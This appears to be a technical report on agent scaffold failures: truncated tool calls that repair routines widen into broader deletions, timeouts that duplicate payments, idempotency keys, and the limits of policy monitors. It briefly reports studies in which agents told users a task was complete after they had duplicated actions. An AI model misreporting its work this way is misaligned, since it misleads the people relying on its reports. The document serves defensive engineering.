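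That rejection is useful because it prompts the scaffold to try again with a higher limit, whereas an object with a blank venue may go straight into a calendar. The stop reason may not reveal the problem either. In the clean-up example, the model closes the object with one token to spare and can then end its response normally, so the stop reason would record a natural finish. A scaffold that follows the providers' advice to check for max_tokens would detect no problem.

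*TruncProof* defends token counting on the grounds that agents often exchange JSON with no person watching, and a parse error can disrupt everything downstream. This is a good argument if the receiving program can't handle parse errors. But a program that can handle them is worse off receiving a wrong value instead, because it gets no error to respond to.

Constrained decoding can hide errors even without a tight limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema on Qwen3-8B's tool calls raised the share with a valid format by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that masks brought five small models to 100% schema validity, but the models still made mistakes in following the instructions. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of this combination, which it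 calls "wrong answer, valid schema". A token limit makes this problem worse because it can force a model to leave out content it would otherwise have got right.

### Searching for a better ending

*TruncProof* proposes choosing tokens more carefully. Greedy decoding doesn't look ahead, so the model may spend its tokens on whitespace early on and have none left for the values. The mask takes effect only when the remaining choices are all poor.

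Beam search keeps several partial outputs, ten in this test, and continues with the most probable ones. It raised exact matches on Gemma2-2B from 21% to 37%. Before committing to a token, Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible continuations to the end of the object and scores each finished text by the probability that the unconstrained model gives it. A text with blank or clipped values tends to score badly, so the search favours shorter formatting and complete values. It raised exact matches on Gemma2-2B to 58%. On Llama2-7B, exact matches rose from 2% to 29% with beam search and to 41% with tree search.

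These searches depend on the token counting. Beam search lowered Outlines' valid outputs on Gemma2-2B from 36 to 4. A text that stops halfway can be more probable than a finished one, so a search for probable text can favour truncated outputs. With the counting mask, every text that reaches the end is complete, so the search compares only finished objects.

The gains require much slower decoding. On Gemma2-2B, each token took 25.7 milliseconds with greedy decoding, 60.8 with beam search and 518.1 with tree search. A 100-token object would therefore take about 2.6 seconds, 6 seconds or 52 seconds. A developer could usually let the model write a longer object with an ordinary decoder in much less time than tree search takes. Tree search makes more sense when the limit can't be raised, for instance because the context window is nearly full.

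Beam search reduced the number of mismatches from 79 to 63, but the number that passed the schema check rose from 41 to 48. Many outputs that had broken the schema now fitted it but were still wrong, so the remaining errors were no easier to find.

SWYB depends on search even more heavily. In SQL tests without beam search, all of its queries remained valid, but only 22.1% of those from Llama-3.1-8B returned the right answer. The same model scored 53.8% with no constraint. The researchers explain that if the model's single suggestion breaks the grammar, the decoder has to use a token proposed by the automaton, which is often a poor choice. With four beams, SWYB's score rose to 60.4%. Its perfect JSON results don't show whether the values in those objects were right, because the researchers didn't measure that.

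### When a shortened output is worth having

Whether to close an output early depends on how useful a partial answer is. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) studies turning sentences into graphs of their meaning, a task where a partial answer is quite useful. The graphs can refer to concepts that the model has yet to introduce, so finishing one can take up to 40 more tokens. Zhang's decoder always stores one complete ending that it has already checked. It accepts the model's preferred token only if it can find a new ending from there that fits the limit. Otherwise, it writes the next token of the stored ending.

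With the ordinary mask, a limit of 68 tokens cut off 74 of 1,132 graphs. Zhang's decoder completed all of them, and the average accuracy score rose from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100. Nearly all of the gain came from those 74 graphs. An invalid graph scores zero and a partly correct one gets partial credit, so completing a cut-off graph in any reasonable way raises its score. By contrast, a partial list of files to keep is more harmful than no list.

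Zhang also tried simpler methods. One stops the model a fixed number of tokens before the limit and uses the rest to close the graph. With 16 tokens held back, this scored about 1.5 points lower than Zhang's decoder at the same limit and put placeholders into 162 graphs. Another lets the model keep writing, then goes back to the last point from which a checked ending would have fitted. This did almost as well as Zhang's decoder, but it deleted up to 23 tokens from an output, which is a problem if another program is reading the text as it arrives. In a second graph format, where finishing mostly means closing brackets, holding back eight tokens scored within 0.06 points of Zhang's decoder. JSON is probably closer to this second format unless the schema has many required fields.

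A limit on one part of the output can keep room for the rest. XGrammar's *EBNF Grammar*, a page from the manual of a constrained decoding engine, gives an example with up to 512 tokens of reasoning followed by a numerical answer. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the mask forces it to end there if the grammar allows. If not, the engine extends the limit to the first point where the reasoning can end. The output stays valid, but the reasoning can exceed 512 tokens, and the limit on the whole response still applies. Such a cap would have suited the Gemini user whose model used part of its output limit on reasoning.

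The schema can also make the decoder return an error instead of leaving items out. Asadulaev's decoder has the length of the shortest valid output before the model writes anything, so it can report then that a limit is too low. In the clean-up example, the shortest valid output is tiny because the grammar accepts an empty list. If the schema required exactly three file numbers, the shortest valid output would take 15 tokens, so with a limit of 12 the decoder would return an error and the tool would delete nothing. This works only if the developer knows in advance how many items the list should have. It also ensures only that the number of items is right, so three wrong file numbers would still pass.

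## Tool calls that are cut off before they are complete

A tool call that the output limit cuts off does no damage if the scaffold discards it. It becomes dangerous if other software first turns it into a call that looks complete, because later checks then find nothing wrong.

### From fragments to execution

Many scaffolds use streaming, so they receive a response in fragments while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes the sequence of events for a tool call. An opening event starts the call, with an empty object as a placeholder for the arguments. Further events carry pieces of the arguments as JSON text, and a closing event ends the call. The scaffold joins the pieces, parses them into an object, validates it against the tool's schema and runs the tool. The stop reason, which shows whether the response hit a limit, arrives in a separate event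 after the calls have closed. A scaffold that runs each call as soon as it closes therefore does so before receiving the stop reason.

By default, Anthropic's API waits until the model has finished writing each argument, validates it, and then sends it on. Developers can turn this off for a tool with the `eager_input_streaming` setting. A long document then starts to arrive almost immediately, but the API no longer validates the JSON, which may be partial or malformed. An older beta header for the same feature still works and turns off validation for every tool that leaves the new setting blank, so a developer can lose the check because of a line of code left over from 2025.

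Anthropic's advice on incomplete tool calls varies from page to page. In its guide to stop reasons, Anthropic tells developers to resend the request with a higher limit. The streaming guide lets developers either raise the limit or repair the partial input, but gives no criteria for when a repair is safe. If the input doesn't parse, the guide tells developers not to run the tool and to return the raw text to the model as an error.

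Some of Anthropic's software can make an unfinished call look finished. *test_partial_json.py*, a test from version 0.75.0 of Anthropic's Python library, gives the library's streaming helper a JSON object that stops in the middle of a text field. In standard mode, the helper drops the unfinished field and returns the rest. With the older header for unbuffered streaming, it keeps the field and treats the partial text as its value, which is useful for showing progress on a screen. In both modes, the result is an ordinary object with no sign that the text stopped early. The first code sample in the streaming guide prints such an object under the label "Complete tool input" without checking the stop reason.

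### How a repair can widen a deletion

Suppose an agent has a tool that deletes the directory at a given `path`. If the optional `dry_run` flag is set, the tool only lists the files it would delete. The model starts writing `{"path":"/srv/data/tmp","dry_run":true}`, but the response reaches its output limit after `{"path":"/srv/data`. Even a call this short can be cut off if reasoning or earlier calls have used up most of the tokens.

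A JSON parser would reject this text because the string and the object are both still open. But the scaffold has a repair routine that closes them by appending a quotation mark and a brace, which produces `{"path":"/srv/data"}`. This parses and passes the schema, which requires only a path that is a string. If a policy checker allows deletions anywhere in `/srv/data`, the call passes that too. The tool then deletes the entire data directory, although the model had only requested a list of what was in one of its subdirectories.

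The outcome depends on where the cut falls:

| Text before the cut | After the repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `{"path":` | no value to complete | none, unless the routine invents a value |
| `{"path":"/` | `{"path":"/"}` | deletes everything the tool can reach |
| `{"path":"/srv/data` | `{"path":"/srv/data"}` | deletes all the data |
| `{"path":"/srv/data/tmp"` | `{"path":"/srv/data/tmp"}` | deletes the right directory, but for real |
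| `{"path":"/srv/data/tmp","dry_run":true` | the intended call | lists the files |

Dropping unfinished values, as Anthropic's helper does in standard mode, prevents the two widened deletions, because the path is removed and the call then fails the schema check for lacking a required field. It doesn't help when the cut comes just after the path, because only the object itself is then unfinished. Constrained decoding doesn't help either, because every text in the left-hand column is a valid beginning of a tool call.

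The repair also undermines the argument that prefix-closed rules still hold after any cut-off. "Never delete `/srv/data`" is such a rule, and the complete run would have obeyed it. But the repaired call isn't in the complete run, so the shortened run is no longer a prefix of the complete one. A policy checker can still enforce the rule if the developer wrote it down and the checker examines the call after the repair, but it can't detect that the repaired call differs from the call the model was generating.

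Field order also matters. Anthropic's structured outputs put required properties first, so the optional `dry_run` comes after `path` even if the schema lists it first. Marking every property as required restores the schema's order. For the deletion tool, it is better to require both fields and keep `dry_run` last. The repaired call `{"path":"/srv/data"}` then fails validation, as does any other call cut off before the flag. Putting the flag first would protect trial runs but not real deletions, because a cut could still shorten the path to a parent directory.

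If the last field of a tool call is required and has only a few possible values, a valid value there means that the earlier fields were not cut off. This works only with decoders that let the token limit cut the text off. A decoder that counts its remaining tokens would shorten the earlier fields and then fill in the last one.

### Half-written files in coding agents

Coding agents often write whole files through tool calls, so they hit the output limit more often than most agents. When they do, the file is usually incomplete.

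Truncation caused two kinds of failure in Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to *fix* (sundapeng, 2026), a code change that the project merged in March. Sometimes the arguments failed validation with an error that didn't mention truncation, so the model sent the same oversized file again, and could keep doing so indefinitely. At other times, the jsonrepair library closed the truncated JSON, the result passed validation, and the tool wrote an incomplete file with no warning.

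Qwen Code already checked for responses that had hit the token limit. But some providers, including Alibaba's own DashScope service, reported the finish reason for truncated output as "stop" instead of "length", so the check never fired. Developers who follow the standard advice to look at the stop reason would have missed these cases too.

The new version examines the text itself. As the fragments arrive, the parser tracks how many brackets are open and whether it is inside a string. If a bracket or string is still open at the end, the scaffold changes the finish reason to "length" and marks the pending calls as truncated. It then refuses to use those calls to write or edit files, and tells the model why. The check has to use the original text because a repair would close whatever was left open.

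The change covers less than it should. It refuses outright only calls that write or edit files, on the grounds that other tools "fail safely at worst". That is plausible for reading a file, the example in the test plan, but it isn't true of a shell command such as `rm -r /srv/data/tmp`, which can delete more than intended if it is cut off, like the deletion call above. The change also leaves out Anthropic's models, on the assumption that Anthropic's API never emits a truncated call, but Anthropic's documentation tells developers to expect incomplete ones.

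BitFun, another open-source project, took a different approach after its research agent kept trying to write long reports, hitting the token limit and starting again from scratch. *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_tokens* (nonoqing, 2026) made BitFun save the part the model had already written. The repair closes the open string and brackets, unless the text ends in a comma or colon, where it would have to invent what comes next. It applies only to tools that write files or notebooks. Truncated shell commands, edits and tasks for other agents still fail, because executing a partial command or search string is unsafe. After a repair, the scaffold tells the model that the file is incomplete and asks it to continue with another call.

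The agent then got stuck in a new way. *fix(agentic): make truncated Write recovery actionable end-to-end* (2026), a follow-up by the same contributor on the same day, explains that the warning told the model to continue with the Edit tool, which the research agent didn't have. The scaffold rejected the model's attempts to use it, so the model repeatedly read the file it had just written. The follow-up gave the agent the Edit tool and told it not to reread the file. It also added a loop detector that rejects a call if the agent has just made the same call three times in a row.

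OpenCode, a third open-source coding agent, failed without running the incomplete call. If a call's arguments didn't parse, it treated the tool as invalid, even when the tool's name was correct. The model got a generic error, wrote the long file again and ran into the same limit. The limit was 32,000 tokens by default, including the model's reasoning, although Claude Opus could write 128,000. OpenCode's loop detector missed the repetition because it looked for identical arguments, and each attempt could break off at a different point. BitFun's detector also compares arguments exactly, so it would probably miss this kind of loop.

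Truncation should have been the first suspicion. CloudWeGo, which develops the agent framework Eino, advises developers that models now rarely write invalid JSON and that arguments which fail to parse are most likely truncated. In April 2026, ahamza360's *fix(opencode): repair malformed JSON in tool call arguments* (2026) proposed that OpenCode repair such arguments, but the project closed it without merging. An error message that named the token limit would have corrected the misdiagnosis with less risk, because repairing the arguments means running a call that nobody has seen in full.

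A dropped connection can also leave a tool call unfinished. Anthropic's *streaming output*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude Code, warns that the event carrying the stop reason may then be missing. If the message ends while a tool call is still open, the scaffold should treat the call's input as incomplete.

### Reject, retry, repair or split

The safest policy is to reject every unfinished call, whatever the tool. The coding agent Shelley has moved towards this policy. As Zeyliger explains in *loop*, it used to retry automatically with a limit of 128,000 tokens. It now records an error about the truncation and tells the model to make smaller changes. Rejecting unfinished calls is easy to implement and prevents altered calls from running, provided the scaffold detects the truncation. But the model has to write the lost text again, and its next attempt may be no shorter.

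Failed attempts can also increase token use. *Large write_file failures amplify token usage* (2026), a bug report for ByteDance's agent framework DeerFlow, gives the token counts for two model calls. Both produced 8,192 tokens of output, which suggests that both hit the same limit. The input grew by 59%, from 29,324 tokens to 46,564, because the error handling could copy the large attempted file back into the conversation. Anthropic's advice to return the raw text with the error has the same drawback for long files. The copy helps with debugging, but a short message about the limit would use much less of the context window.

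If a scaffold retries with a higher limit, the model doesn't have to change its plan. Qwen's *Adaptive Output Token Escalation Design* describes how Qwen Code does this. The default limit is 8,000 tokens, down from 32,000, because a provider reserves computing capacity in proportion to the limit and 99% of responses use fewer than 5,000. If a response is truncated and the user hasn't set a limit, Qwen Code discards the response and sends the request again with the model's full output limit, which is about 131,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6.

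The low default makes economic sense, but it also makes cut-offs routine. According to Qwen, fewer than 1% of requests are truncated. If the rate were 0.5% and truncations were independent, an agent run with 200 responses would have a 63% chance of at least one. Long writes probably cluster in certain tasks, so many runs would have no truncations and others would have several. Either way, the code that handles truncated calls will run often enough for its bugs to matter.

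If the longer response also hits its limit, Qwen Code keeps the partial text and asks the model to resume, up to three times. This works better for prose than for tool calls, because a model can't finish a JSON string in a new response unless the scaffold joins the two halves correctly. Anthropic lets developers continue truncated text but tells them to request an incomplete tool call again.

After those attempts, Qwen Code rejects the write and tells the model to create a skeleton of the file and fill it in with edits. Each call is then short enough to finish, and the scaffold never has to guess a missing ending, but the file remains incomplete until the last edit. If another program might read it in the meantime, the agent can build it under a temporary name and rename it once the file is complete.

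Repairing cut-off calls according to tool type, as BitFun does, saves the most work, because a model that has written 30,000 tokens of a report can continue from there. The drawback is that someone has to decide correctly, for each tool, whether a partial call is safe to run.

These policies also work well together. For a deletion, retrying with a higher limit is clearly better than repairing the call, because the complete call needs only a few more tokens. For a very long file, even the highest available limit may be too low, so splitting or repairing the call may be the only way to finish.

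### When only the last of several calls is incomplete

A response can contain several tool calls. The model writes them in order, so if an output limit cuts one off, the earlier calls are still complete. Suppose a response contains calls to add a line to a log, send an invoice and delete a temporary directory, and the limit cuts off the deletion call. The scaffold could run the two complete calls and report an error for the deletion, or it could run nothing and request the whole response again. If it runs the complete calls and then requests the whole response again, the customer gets two invoices.

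Qwen Code had a bug where the scaffold didn't clear its list of pending tool calls before retrying a truncated response (wenshao, 2026, *fix(core): recover from truncated tool calls via multi-turn continuation*). Calls from the truncated response stayed on the list with the new ones, so the same action could run twice. The fix empties the list at each retry.

Clearing the list of tool calls helps only if none of them has run. A scaffold that starts each call as soon as the model finishes writing it may have sent an invoice before the model was cut off while writing a deletion call. The scaffold then has to keep the truncated response in the conversation and request only what is missing. Anthropic's API rejects a follow-up request if any of these calls lacks a result, so the scaffold also has to supply a result for the deletion call that reports it as incomplete.

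Qwen Code is stricter than this with file changes. It marks all the pending calls in a truncated response, so it refuses complete edits along with the unfinished one. This wastes some work if the edits are independent, but it is sensible if they belong together, for example when one edit renames a function and the next updates the code that uses it. A scaffold usually can't tell whether edits belong together, but the developer of a particular set of tools often can.

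### When a partial argument is harmless

The scaffold doesn't know how an unfinished call would have ended, so a rule for running part of it has to cover every possible ending. Let p be the text before the cut, R(p) the call that the repair routine makes from it, and E(c) the set of changes that a call c would make. Running the repaired call is harmless if

E(R(p)) ⊆ E(c) for every valid call c that begins with p,

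and if the result would be acceptable should the agent stop there. The repaired call may do less than the model intended, but nothing different.

The deletion fails the test because one valid call that begins with `{"path":"/srv/data` is the trial run, which changes nothing, so deleting even one file does more than that call would. A cut-off call to any other tool also fails if an optional flag that cancels or redirects the action could still have followed. So does a call in which a number, filter or list of exceptions was cut short, such as the clean-up tool's list of files to keep.

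Writing text to a new file usually meets the first condition, because the file would have started with the same text whatever the model wrote next. This holds only if the path is complete, no later argument can change what the tool does, and the repair discards any half-written character at the end.

Whether it also passes the second condition depends on the file. Half a draft report is fine, but half a list of firewall rules could leave a server exposed. If the tool overwrites an existing file, the old version is gone before the new one is complete. BitFun decides by the tool's name, which doesn't distinguish these cases. A stricter version would repair only calls that create new files, and would save each file under a temporary name until the agent had finished it.

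A truncated edit can damage a file in ways that are easy to miss. An edit typically names a passage to find and the text to put in its place. A shortened search passage may match somewhere else in the file, and a shortened replacement deletes code that the full version would have kept. Truncated messages are also a problem, because an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

Reading a file changes nothing, so it meets both conditions. But a shortened path can refer to a different file, possibly a confidential one, so any access check has to use the repaired path.

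A scaffold can't practically work out every way an unfinished shell command might have ended and what each version would do. It should reject the command even if it looks complete, since `rm -r /srv/data` is a valid command with the rest of its path cut off.

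## Tool timeouts that leave the outcome unknown

Even when a scaffold sends a complete, permitted tool call, the reply may not arrive before the timeout. The tool may or may not have carried out the action. If the scaffold treats the timeout as a failure and sends the call again, the same action may happen twice.

### What the scaffold knows after a timeout

Suppose an agent pays suppliers through a payment service. It sends a request to pay invoice 417, and the scaffold waits 30 seconds without getting an answer. The right next step depends on something the scaffold can't see:

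| What happened to the request | Invoice 417 at the timeout | If the scaffold sends the request again |
|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | unpaid | paid once |
| The service is still working on it | unpaid so far | paid twice |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | paid | paid twice |

Cancelling a request after a timeout can still leave its outcome unknown. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), a client whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. The client should also ignore any reply that arrives after the cancellation. Ignoring late replies keeps the client simple, but a late reply may be the only message that reveals the outcome. Since this rule is a recommendation,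 a scaffold could record late replies instead.

Commands on the agent's own computer cause the same problem. Many local tool servers communicate through standard input and output, so the client has no separate connection to close for each request. It has to send a cancellation message, and if it just stops waiting, the command keeps running. Killing the command doesn't undo the work it has already done. A script killed while renaming 1,000 files may have renamed 600, and any background process it started may still be running.

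A time limit can also stop a command without resetting the program it ran in. *SolutionsX* (2026) describes a physics toolkit in which agents run code in a long-lived session, because loading the software takes most of a minute. When code exceeds its time budget, the toolkit stops it but keeps the session and all its state. Variables the code had already changed presumably keep their new values, so a second attempt may start from a different state than the first.

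### How "pay each invoice once" breaks

Suppose a policy checker allows a payment if the invoice is genuine, the supplier is approved and the amount is under a cap. The payment for invoice 417 passes the check, but the call times out. The agent tries again, and the checker allows the second call for the same reasons. If the first payment went through, the supplier has now been paid twice, even though both calls met the policy.

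"Pay each invoice once" combines a safety property, that the agent never pays an invoice twice, with a liveness property, that it eventually pays every invoice. A monitor could enforce the safety property by blocking any second attempt, but then an invoice would stay unpaid if the first request never arrived. To enforce both, the monitor would need a record of which payments went through, not just which calls the agent made. Schneider's condition that every relevant step must reach the monitor fails here, because the payment happens on someone else's server and the reply never arrives.

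If 2% of calls time out and half of those took effect, 10,000 payments produce 200 timeouts, of which 100 went through. Retrying every timed-out call without checking duplicates those 100 payments, or 1% of all payments, while never retrying leaves the other 100 invoices unpaid. At a 1% duplication rate, an agent that makes 50 payments has about a 39% chance of duplicating at least one, if timeouts are independent.

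Client libraries often retry automatically, before the model sees an error. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect on agents using six simulated services, with a hidden record of every action that took effect. In faulty episodes, automatic retries reduced how often agents did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%. Users would rarely have learned about duplicated actions from the agents. In a larger test without automatic retries, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

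### Checking before retrying

An agent can look for the effect of an action before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. They tested it against four failure modes:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the tool has started or finished the action, but the reply doesn't arrive in time.
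- **Delayed visibility:** the action has taken effect, but a read soon afterwards still returns the old state.
- **Partial success:** only some parts of the action take effect, and the tool may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because someone else changed the record after the agent last read it.

For each action, a developer writes a postcondition, a test of the state that should exist afterwards. For an invoice row, it requires the right invoice number and amount, because a half-written row would pass a test that only checked whether the row exists. The wrapper sends the call with a key that identifies the action. If the tool reports a clear success or failure, the wrapper passes this on. If the result is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and checks the postcondition. It reports success if the postcondition holds and resends the call with the same key if not.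 If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper doesn't resend the call.

The experiment used Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row and create a matching record. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, and the other faults became more common as it rose. Mansoor and colleagues ran each method 25 times per task and fault level, for 300 runs in total, and gave both methods the same sequence of faults. The comparison agent had instructions to retry directly, without checking or using keys.

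| Task | Faults | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

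Duplicates fell in every setting. The paper calls the reduction significant in all of them, but its p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold (0.050 and 0.062). The customer task also succeeded in every run, even though 20% of runs had duplicates. The published success condition covers only the customer's status and activation time, so a run with two welcome messages could probably still count as a success.

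A separate test on the customer task compared the parts of the wrapper. Blind retrying gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking without retrying gave 80% success and 20% duplicates, and the full wrapper gave 72% success and 28% duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but the tool can also fail again during the retry.

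The wrapper probably helps weak models more than strong ones, which often check the outcome without being told to. Li tested a similar wrapper on four newer models. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell by one percentage point for the other two.

By design, the wrapper checks the postcondition only after an ambiguous result, so it accepts a partial update that the tool reports as a success. If a read returns old data that doesn't show a finished action, the wrapper can repeat that action. The key prevents a duplicate in that case, but only if the tool supports keys. When the tool clearly reports a stale conflict, the wrapper passes it back to the agent, which has to read the record again and decide whether the action still makes sense. Developers also have to write every postcondition by hand.

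### When the first request is still running

Checks are most misleading when the original request hasn't finished. Li's main test covered nine models, six of which Li classed as frontier models. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, those six duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. They checked, correctly found that the action hadn't happened yet, and retried, and then the original request also took effect.

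Li proved that checking the state before retrying can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once if the action isn't idempotent and the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. Suppose a request times out at t₀, reads lag behind the true state by λ, and the agent always completes the task by t₀ + T if the original request never takes effect. To do that, it must resend the request by t₀ + T. Now suppose the original request takes effect at t₀ + δ, where δ > T + λ. Every read before the retry returns the same result as in the first case, so the agent resends the request and the action happens twice.

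If the service guarantees that every request finishes within Δ of the timeout at t₀, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, where λ is the read lag, and then check the outcome. With the 90-second delay, waiting 120 seconds plus any known read lag gave 99% exactly-once success. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting up to an hour gave only 84% exactly-once success, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

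A bad check can lead to more duplicate writes than no check at all. The frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes they could read back, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no way to check, they asked the simulated human operator in 87% of cases, and the operator knew whether the write had gone through.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but paying it isn't. An idempotency key is a unique string that the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise repeats. If the original request and the retry have the same key, the service carries out only one of them, regardless of which arrives first.

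Li reran the tests with services that accepted keys on every write. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused duplicates. The other failures came from two retries for which the agent had made up a new key. In one, it appended "-retry1" to the original key, so the service could not match the retry to the first request.

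Idempotency keys work only while the service stores them. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company saves the first result for each key and returns it for every repeat, even if that result was a server error. Stripe rejects a repeat with different parameters, so a retry can fail if the model rewords the payment description. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes, so an agent that waits an hour for a person to approve a retry would miss it.

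A retry can also arrive while the first request is still running. The payment company Adyen then returns an "already processed or in progress" error. If a scaffold treats this as an ordinary failure and retries with a new idempotency key, it creates the duplicate that the old key prevented.

Letting the scaffold manage the keys is safer than leaving them to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the correct key for a timed-out action and, in some prompts, an extra key that wasn't valid for it. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the correct key every time.

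The scaffold can generate a random key, as Stripe suggests, or compute one from the contents of the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses computed keys and makes them mandatory for all writes, partly because agents may repeat calls after losing part of their history. The same call always produces the same key, so the service can recognize the repeat. But if a customer wants two identical orders on the same day, the service treats the second as a repeat too. Mansoor and colleagues include the approximate time in the key, which separates orders placed far enough apart. The wrapper must then save the key for retries, because a key recomputed later may contain a different time. A random key can separate identical orders without relying on the time, but the scaffold must save it before sending the request, or a crash could lose it.

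Idempotency keys work only if the tool uses them. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. That leaves it to client-side developers, who may implement it badly or overlook it.

### Status queries

The scaffold can query the service for the status of a particular request. This is more informative than looking for the effect, because the service can report that it is still working. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines such a query. The server can respond to a tool call with a task ID instead of holding a connection open, and the client then polls the task's status until it is completed, failed or cancelled. The server must store the task durably before it returns the ID, and the client should save the ID so that it can resume polling after a crash.

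The server creates the task ID, so if the first reply is lost, the client has no ID with which to look up the task. The extension also has no method for listing tasks. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that servers often can't tell which tasks belong to which client, so a list could expose other people's tasks. A task ID therefore helps more with slow work than with lost replies. An idempotency key can help when the first reply is lost, because the client creates the key before sending anything.

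Status queries also rely on the service keeping its records long enough and on the status showing what took effect. An MCP server may delete a task once its stated lifetime has passed. A "failed" status means that an error occurred during execution, but part of the work may still have taken effect. The server doesn't have to stop a task when asked to cancel it.

### How much the interface changes

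Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested how much agents benefit when tools offer these features. Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can send it a valid request, and operable if the agent can also find out how to continue safely when something goes wrong. Let h and h′ be two histories that look the same to the agent, such as a lost payment and a completed one, and let A(h) be the set of safe next actions after h. The agent is stuck when

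A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅,

because whatever it does is wrong in one of the two cases. A status query or a check of the resulting state helps by making the histories look different. A key instead makes retrying safe in both, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in.

The experiment varied only the interface and kept the task, starting state, fault and model the same. Wang ran it with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six types of workload, which gave 2,385 results. In one workload, the service completed an action and then dropped the reply. Interfaces that identified repeated actions and made them harmless reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). In another, the data or the agent's permissions changed before the agent acted. Interfaces that checked for such changes reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points.

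The ability to check on an interrupted call and resume it, and storage that preserves the call's state through a crash, each raised recovery by 100 points. These gains are less impressive than they look, because each workload removed exactly what the feature being tested supplies. The results still show that the models had no workaround of their own.

Checking the resulting state reduced false final reports by 27.8 points on average. The reduction was 35.4 points for Qwen, 47.9 for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, which was already cautious enough to avoid the errors. A better model can therefore replace some interface features, but Li's proof shows that it can't replace keys when requests are slow. Wang designed the workloads to trigger each fault, so the figures don't show how often agents would encounter them in ordinary use.

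### What to do after a timeout

Liu and colleagues give a strict rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of situations consistent with what the scaffold has observed and what the service guarantees. A retry is justified if

a valid key protects it, or for every w ∈ W, the first attempt has ended and had no effect.

By this rule, a retry that succeeds by luck is still a mistake. Luna's retry with the invalid key completed the task correctly if the original request had failed, but it would have caused a duplicate if the original had succeeded.

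The rule doesn't account for how bad a duplicate would be, so the table below relaxes it for actions the agent can reverse. "Checkable" means the scaffold can query the request's status or inspect the resulting state.

| Idempotent, or protected by a key? | Checkable? | Reversible? | What the scaffold should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | Repeat the identical call, with the same key if it has one, while the service still remembers that key. |
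| no | yes | yes | Wait as long as the service may need, then check. If there is no effect, retry, check again later and reverse any duplicate. |
| no | yes | no | Wait, then check. Retry only if the service confirms that the first attempt ended without effect. Otherwise ask a person. |
| no | no | yes | Don't retry. Reverse the action if that is harmless when nothing happened. Otherwise ask a person. |
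| no | no | no | Don't retry. Record the outcome as unknown and ask a person. |

Even an idempotent action can overwrite a later change. Suppose an agent sends a request to set a price to 10, the call times out, and a colleague then sets the price to 12. If the original request takes effect late, or the agent repeats it, the price goes back to 10. A conditional write prevents this because it specifies which version of the record to change, and the service rejects it if the record has changed since that version.

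An action counts as reversible only if a temporary duplicate is acceptable. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while, and the second payment might have overdrawn the account. Reversing an action also takes another tool call, which can itself time out. If the original request is still running, it may take effect after the reversal.

The scaffold should tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without promising to resolve it. One of Li's safeguards told the model that, before any identical retry, it would check whether the original request had taken effect. With this safeguard and slow requests, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard did check each time, but the original request had not yet taken effect.

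## Runs that hit a budget between related actions

A run can stop between related actions even if every tool call has succeeded. Developers cap whole runs by money, tokens, number of steps or elapsed time, and these limits apply regardless of which actions belong together. For example, an agent booking a trip might reserve a flight, then reach its spending limit before it reserves the hotel. The flight booking was permitted and completed successfully, but the customer has no hotel.

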